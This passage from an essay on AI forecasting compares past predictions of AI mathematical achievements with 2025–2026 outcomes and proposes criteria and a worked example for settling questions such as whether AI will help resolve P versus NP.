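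Metaculus users pushed their forecasts later in the period before OpenAI's proof came out. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) collects forecasts of when an AI system working independently will settle one of the problems and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025, the median answer was December 2033, with a 39 percent chance before 2030. By June 2026, three months before OpenAI's proof, the median had moved to December 2035 and the chance before 2030 had fallen to 26.5 percent. The question had fewer than 20 forecasters both times, so one or two new ones could explain the change. The late dates could still be right, because no journal has yet published either proof and people contributed to both. In November 2025, a larger group of 61 expected the next solution by anyone, human or machine,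 around September 2031, according to a forecast shown beside isinlor's *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020).

### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

Forecasters did better when they predicted benchmark scores about a year ahead. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, surveyed forecasters on what AI systems would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with the results. The table shows both, along with two of Steinhardt's 2021 questions.

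| Benchmark | Predicted for | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far too slow |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% | Too slow |
| FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
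| Cybench (hacking tasks) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |

The FrontierMath forecast may have been lucky, because 42 percent of the problems turned out to be faulty. With a sound answer key, the models of 2025 would probably have scored above 40.7 percent, and the forecast would have underestimated their progress. Epoch AI also expected fewer errors. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it allowed for errors in 10 percent of the problems and considered that a cautious assumption.

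Some bettors overestimated how well AI would do on the same benchmark. In *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a market with 14 traders, prices at one point implied a 59 percent chance of a score of at least 50 percent. That forecast scores 0.35, a little worse than a coin flip. Traders priced the range that contained the actual result at 12 percent.

The LEAP experts again underestimated progress in their longer-range forecasts. In 2025, their median forecast for the best system's score on FrontierMath's three easier tiers by 2030 was 75 percent, and the public's was 50 percent. Only 23 percent of the experts expected a score of 90 percent or more. Within a year, Astra had saturated Tier 4, which is harder than the tiers in the forecast.

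### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Several of these forecasters had almost no data on progress. One of Steinhardt's readers recalled that when the MATH forecasts began, researchers had published results for only a couple of systems. Christiano admitted that for the IMO there was practically no trend to extrapolate. In such cases, a forecaster can look at what usually happens to new benchmarks. The same reader cited LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. That precedent would have been a good reason to give a score of 50 percent on MATH more than a tiny chance, though not to expect it.

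Some forecasters had also missed recent news. In the first round of FRI's tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance to a MATH score above 55 percent in 2024. Minerva reached 50.3 percent at about the time they answered, and they raised their forecasts substantially in the next round.

Readers of Christiano's post who knew the IMO well warned against assuming that AI would progress from easier problems to harder ones as people do. People who can solve the hardest problems can nearly always solve easier ones. One reader, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, explained that a computer can solve many geometry problems by brute calculation, while combinatorics problems usually need a new idea. He thought a specialised program might have scored 35 points in 2015, which is often enough for gold, without being close to solving the hardest problem.

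The LEAP experts with high forecasts took IMO gold as a sign that Millennium problems were coming within reach. One mathematician with a low forecast replied that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. That is true for people, but how hard a problem is for people doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for AI. In the same month that OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, Astra failed on nearly all the Erdős conjectures in Epoch's benchmark, although most mathematicians would consider them far easier. Mayland had warned himself against assuming that the two match. He thought a problem that seems extremely hard to people might be relatively easy for a system with enormous computing power.

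Litt has also underestimated AI. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He offered three-to-one odds, which make sense only if he thought his chance of losing was below 25 percent. In his February 2026 essay, he wrote that he now expected to lose. In March he told Howlett that AI had done better than he expected on First Proof's first batch. He still thinks progress may stay uneven, as the title of his Epoch AI interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, suggests. The bet is not settled, so his change of mind is evidence about his earlier confidence rather than about who will win.

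LEAP's summary of the experts' reasoning on the Millennium problems has seven themes, including benchmarks, base rates and whether today's kind of AI model is good enough. None is about how much computing power a company might devote to a single problem. A forecaster who pictured one chatbot working on Navier–Stokes was picturing far less computing power than OpenAI's 10,000 agents used.

Some people who did consider spending also misjudged it. Christiano noted correctly in 2022 that investment in theorem proving had always been low, which seemed a good reason for doubt. But the money that led to IMO gold went mostly into general language models. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said the company had not used a narrow method built for the task, in an announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Steinhardt made a smaller mistake of this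 kind in his 2022 forecast, where he allowed for larger models but forgot that companies would also train them on more data.

### Whether people remember only the surprises

A sceptic could object that this record is selective. People talk about the IMO bet because the less likely outcome happened. If AI had failed to win gold, Christiano would have gained his eighth of a bit and few would remember the bet. Hardly anyone mentions the Metaculus users who gave AI a 1 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem before July 2025, although they were right.

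Selective memory cannot explain the results of Steinhardt's contest or FRI's tournament, because their questions were chosen in advance and nobody could drop the dull results afterwards. Steinhardt's contest had four benchmarks. Progress in the first year was faster than predicted on three and slower on the fourth, which tests whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. FRI's tournament had four questions about AI achievements, including MATH and the IMO. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

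But the misses on MATH, MMLU and the IMO are closer to one large mistake than to three separate ones. All three results depended on language models improving quickly, so a forecaster who underestimated that would be wrong on all of them. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* suggests that the LEAP panel may be making the same mistake on coding benchmarks.

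The tournament's participants did not generally underestimate technological progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Across the 38 questions that FRI has scored, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Assuming no change worked well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, most of which did not happen.

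The median forecast has been a reasonable guide to scores on established benchmarks a year ahead, so raising every forecast to correct for past misses on AI would be a mistake. The case for a higher number is strongest when the question is several years away, the benchmark is new, or a company could decide to spend far more than anyone has before.

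## Writing a forecast question that can be settled

In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet Daniel Litt, at even odds, that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. thezvi reports that Schwartz won $200. If they had agreed to count only a proof published in a refereed journal, Litt would almost certainly have won.

### Four rules for the same event

The table applies four rules to the claim "AI proves the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026". It does not yet cover how much of the work the AI did.

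| Rule | Date met | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publicly claims a proof | 20 November 2026 | Yes |
| Experts certify a formal proof | 21 November 2026 | Yes |
| A refereed journal publishes the proof | Not by early December; perhaps between spring 2027 and 2033 | Almost certainly no |
| The Clay Institute awards its prize | Late 2028 at the very earliest | No |

The range for the journal assumes that a refereed journal takes from three and a half months (the *Annals of Formalized Mathematics*, for the paper on zeta functions) to seven years (the *Annals of Mathematics*, for Hales's proof).

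A public claim is easy to confirm but is weak evidence by itself. People send mathematicians supposed proofs of famous conjectures all the time, so long before Alpöge, somebody had surely met a rule that requires only a public claim. Kumar's deliberately false disproof of the Collatz conjecture would have met it too.

Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* mixes two of the rules. Its criteria first require "strong evidence" that OpenAI found the first valid proof, but later contradict this by making any OpenAI document that claims a proof "sufficient to trigger a YES resolution", provided nobody has released a valid proof earlier. Alpöge's proof came first, so the answer is no on either reading.

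A certified formal proof is the best rule for settling a question about what AI can do. The Clay rule suits questions about the institute, but bettors need to know the institute's procedures. In June 2026, Solflare's market *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* implied a 13 percent chance of an award before 2028. The institute waits two years after publication, so the winning proof would have had to be in print by the end of 2025, and mathematicians had accepted no proof published by then. The market's rules also exclude "a counterexample or disproof". Traders could argue at length about whether that excludes OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which shows that smooth motion can break down.

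A Polymarket question for 2025, which the market tracker Struct records, was looser. It would also have resolved to yes if the institute had announced "otherwise that any one of these problems has been solved". No announcement tested that wording in 2025, but one would have in 2026. On 11 September the institute announced that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Traders would have disagreed about whether "apparently" was enough for the question to resolve to yes.

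### Separate deadlines for the proof and the checking

If Alpöge had waited until 31 December to release his proof, the certification would have come in 2027. A question about whether AI will prove something "by the end of 2026" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the release date or the certification date counts.

Polymarket had this problem with a question about whether a company would sell any of its bitcoin by a given date. The company sold some in the last week of May 2026 and disclosed the sale on 1 June. The price of "yes" jumped to 81 percent. Polymarket then announced that the date of confirmation counted, not the date of the sale. The price fell almost to zero, and one trader lost $500,000, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*.

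The remedy is to set one deadline for releasing the proof and a later one for checking it. How much later depends on the form of the proof:

| Result | Released | How long checking took |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, in Lean | November 2026 | Certified in a day |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, in prose and Lean | September 2026 | About five weeks until formalization experts saw little doubt |
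| Navier–Stokes without an outside force, in prose | November 2026 | Cannot finish until the team releases a data file |
| Poincaré conjecture, in prose | 2003 | Seven years to the Clay prize |
| Kepler conjecture, in prose and computer code | 1998 | Seven years to publication, 16 to a formal proof |

Even a Lean version does not guarantee quick agreement. In early December, people had still not verified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution with the same certainty as the Riemann proof, according to a BBC report cited in Știrile ProTV's *Un matematician a rezolvat o problemă veche de 160 de ani*.

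A disproof can be quick to check without Lean because it may need only one counterexample. The Jacobian conjecture says, roughly, that if a map built from polynomials passes a certain test, another such map can undo it. On 19 July 2026, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the conjecture and posted the result on social media. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have since verified the result.

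Some forecast questions already separate the date a proof appears from the date the question is resolved. A Manifold question about AI solving any of 129 open conjectures, copied by the site Coinrithm, goes by the date the proof appears, then stays open for "a significant amount of time" so that people can dispute it. On Metaculus, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* closes at the end of 2029 but has until the end of 2034 to resolve. Five years is about right for checking a prose proof of a famous conjecture, and more than enough for a Lean proof.

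### How much of the work was the AI's

"AI proves" could mean anything from a mathematician using ChatGPT to write some Lean code to a machine working alone. Three levels cover most cases:

| Level | What people contribute | Evidence for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | The main ideas | Dated notes that contain those ideas before the AI produced them | Alexeev and Mixon's Erdős problem, for which ChatGPT wrote the Lean proof |
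| Mainly AI | The problem, and perhaps an approach | Complete logs in which most of the decisive steps first appear in the AI's output | The Riemann hypothesis, on Alpöge's account |
| Autonomous | Only the problem and the computing power | Complete logs without mathematical hints, and a count of all attempts | AlphaProof Nexus's Erdős proofs |

Logs are the best evidence, but companies rarely publish them in full. Outsiders can also give the same model the problem with no hints and see whether it succeeds, as researchers did with the unit distance conjecture. The model's training data must end before the proof appeared, or the model may reproduce the proof from that data.

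Claude's August result on the zeta function looks close to autonomous, since Claude chose the question as well as answering it. Anthropic's staff told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, but it soon gave up and turned to the related question of what share of the nontrivial zeros must have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent do, and Claude raised that bound to 67.2 percent, according to Scientific American. This account relies on Anthropic's own blog post.

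The Riemann proof itself was not autonomous, because Alpöge chose the approach. By his account, Claude then outpaced him, which fits "mainly AI". Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP that he did not think "any human was about to find this". But Nestor Guillen of New York University thought the back-and-forth Alpöge described showed AI working "more like a tool" (Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*). Neither man had seen a log. If a log showed that choosing the approach was most of the difficulty, "assisted" would be the better label.

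Real forecast questions would classify the same proof differently. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* has one answer for an AI system that works "(mostly) independently" and another for substantial contributions from both humans and AI. Early in 2026, traders gave the first a 3 percent chance and the second 20 percent. Alpöge's account fits the second answer, though the question also requires publication in a prestigious journal.

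The question that Coinrithm copied accepts a collaboration only if the AI did more than 90 percent of the work. Claude may well have written more than 90 percent of the 17 million lines, but nobody can say what percentage of the work lies in choosing the right approach. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* requires publication in a refereed journal and credit to the AI as "principal solver". Most journals do not allow an AI system to be an author, so that credit would have to appear in the text of the paper.

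### Questions that people disputed or clarified

Questions on betting markets can be hard to settle even when they use plainer words than "prove". About $57 million of trading depended on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl. Adams (2026) recounts in *It's Not On The House* that she appeared briefly in the background of another singer's show, without a microphone.

In mathematics, the best examples come from the 2025 Olympiad, where OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems reached gold-medal level. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved to yes for mathematics, but its creator had to clarify on 21 July how to treat Olympiads in other subjects that include laboratory work. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to no eight days later because it required a system that some outsiders could already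 use. A Polymarket question with $1 million in trades relied on two outside projects, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Math Olympiad, to show that an AI had won. "No" cost 99.9 cents in the last trades Struct lists.

These differences may have affected prices before the contest too. In the discussion of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, one trader noticed that the probability was about 30 percent on real-money markets and 70 percent on Manifold. Another guessed that the real-money markets required an open-source system. If so, the gap came largely from the wording.

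Another dispute was about how much help a model could have. Researchers had reached a gold-level score by adding software around an older model, and they had apparently given it small hints on two problems. A trader in Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* argued that the added software should disqualify the result unless somebody had announced it before the contest. The trader admitted to having a stake in the outcome.

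Some questions contain plain mistakes. One on Manifold about the Millennium Prize Problems lists "the Diophantine Equation" among them and leaves out P versus NP. Another on the site, *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?*, counts "an officially accepted CMI submission" as evidence, but the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) takes no submissions.

### A template

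P versus NP is a good test for a template because it was still open on 27 November 2026, according to The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026). If P = NP, a computer can efficiently solve any problem, such as a large Sudoku, whose solutions it can efficiently check.

Here are criteria for "Will AI help to settle P versus NP in 2027?" Square brackets mark names to fill in.

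1. Statement: the proof must establish P = NP or P ≠ NP, exactly as written in the attached Lean challenge file. [Two complexity theorists] and [a Mathlib reviewer] approved this file before the question opened. A proof that P = NP counts even if it provides no usable algorithm. A proof that the standard axioms cannot decide the question does not count.
2. Checks: the complete Lean proof must be public, pass comparator against the challenge file, and use only Lean's three standard axioms. The official kernel and two independent checkers must accept it.
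3. Judge: [name] decides whether the proof meets these criteria, and [name] is the substitute. Neither may bet on the question or work for a company that claims a proof.
4. Deadline for the proof: the authors must release the full argument, in prose or Lean, between 1 January and 31 December 2027 (UTC).
5. Deadline for verification: a Lean version of that argument, with at most minor repairs, must pass the checks by 30 June 2028. Otherwise the answer is no, even if the proof later turns out to be correct.
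6. Partial results: proofs that depend on an unproved conjecture, cover only some kinds of computation, or settle a related problem do not count.
7. Earlier work: the authors may build on published results. If a complete proof was already public before 1 January 2027, the question is void.
8. The AI's part: an AI system must have helped to find or formalize the proof. A question that requires "mainly AI" or "autonomous" should also require public logs, and treat the proof as "assisted" if there are none.

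The clause about algorithms matters because the computer scientist Donald Knuth has long argued that P may equal NP but that a proof might be of little use. The Block explains that such a proof could show that a fast algorithm exists without showing how to build one.

The clause about axioms would matter less for the Riemann hypothesis. A trader in Manifold's OpenAI question pointed out that proving the hypothesis undecidable would also prove it true, because a computation could eventually find a counterexample if it were false. That reasoning does not work for P versus NP.

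The rule on earlier work excludes cases like the ten Erdős problems that GPT-5 "solved" by finding old papers. A trader raised the same worry about Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, which lets the AI browse the internet. The creator replied that there was no proof online. That was true then, but it would have changed as soon as somebody posted one.

### A worked forecast for P versus NP

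This forecast is an illustration. Several of its numbers are guesses, and its purpose is to show where each one enters.

Bergal's half-life of 117 years implies a hazard rate of about 0.006 a year for a famous conjecture, so the base rate for a proof in 2027 is about 0.6 percent.

TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor* points out that people solved one Millennium problem in 26 years, while AI has solved two in about three months if both proofs hold up. Those three months would be a misleading sample because they begin with a success. Over the whole of 2026, two solutions among six open problems would give a hazard rate of about 0.4 a year, almost 70 times the human rate.

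P versus NP probably deserves less than that average. The problems that suit AI best tend to fall first, and complexity theorists have proved that several of their standard methods cannot settle this one. On the other side, OpenAI and Anthropic proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, in November, and the Riemann hypothesis fell only 45 days after OpenAI announced its weaker relative. The illustration assumes a quarter of the 2026 average, or 0.1 a year, at the start of 2027. It also assumes that the rate doubles during the year. The chance of a proof in 2027 is then

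1 − exp(−0.1 / ln 2) ≈ 13 percent.

**Verification.** Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the authors supply a Lean version, and that such a version has a 95 percent chance of passing every check by 30 June 2028. If they release only prose, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that somebody formalizes it in time. The chance that verification finishes is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86 percent, so the forecast is

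0.134 × 0.86 ≈ 12 percent.

This also assumes that nobody settles the problem in the last weeks of 2026, and that any proof in 2027 will have had some help from AI. The result depends mostly on the starting hazard rate:

| Hazard rate at the start of 2027 | Chance of a proof in 2027 | Forecast, including verification |
|---|---|---|
| Human record only, not growing | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| One-tenth of the 2026 average | 6% | 5% |
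| One-quarter of the 2026 average | 13% | 12% |
| The full 2026 average | 44% | 38% |

The standard of proof matters as much. If the criteria required publication in a refereed journal by 30 June 2028, and a correct proof had a one in ten chance of being published by then, the 12 percent forecast would drop to about 1 percent. If the criteria required the Clay prize to be awarded by that date, the forecast would drop to zero, because of the prize's two-year wait. If a public claim were enough, the forecast should be close to 100 percent.

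Forecasters have disagreed even more widely. In November 2025, 21 people on Metaculus gave September 2072 as their median date for resolving P versus NP, according to a forecast shown beside isinlor's question. A year later, in the week after the Riemann proof, the probability on a real-money market that somebody would resolve it before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. thezvi called the jump an overreaction, though he thought 5 percent had been too low. The method above would give 50 percent only if P versus NP began 2027 with a hazard rate about one and a half times the 2026 average for all six problems.

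The traders may have inside information. thezvi also describes Claude giving a 0.05 percent chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window and calling anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. Claude's biggest mistake was to ignore the possibility that people were asking because somebody already had a proof. The 12 percent for P versus NP is not based on inside information either, and a credible rumour would justify a much higher number.
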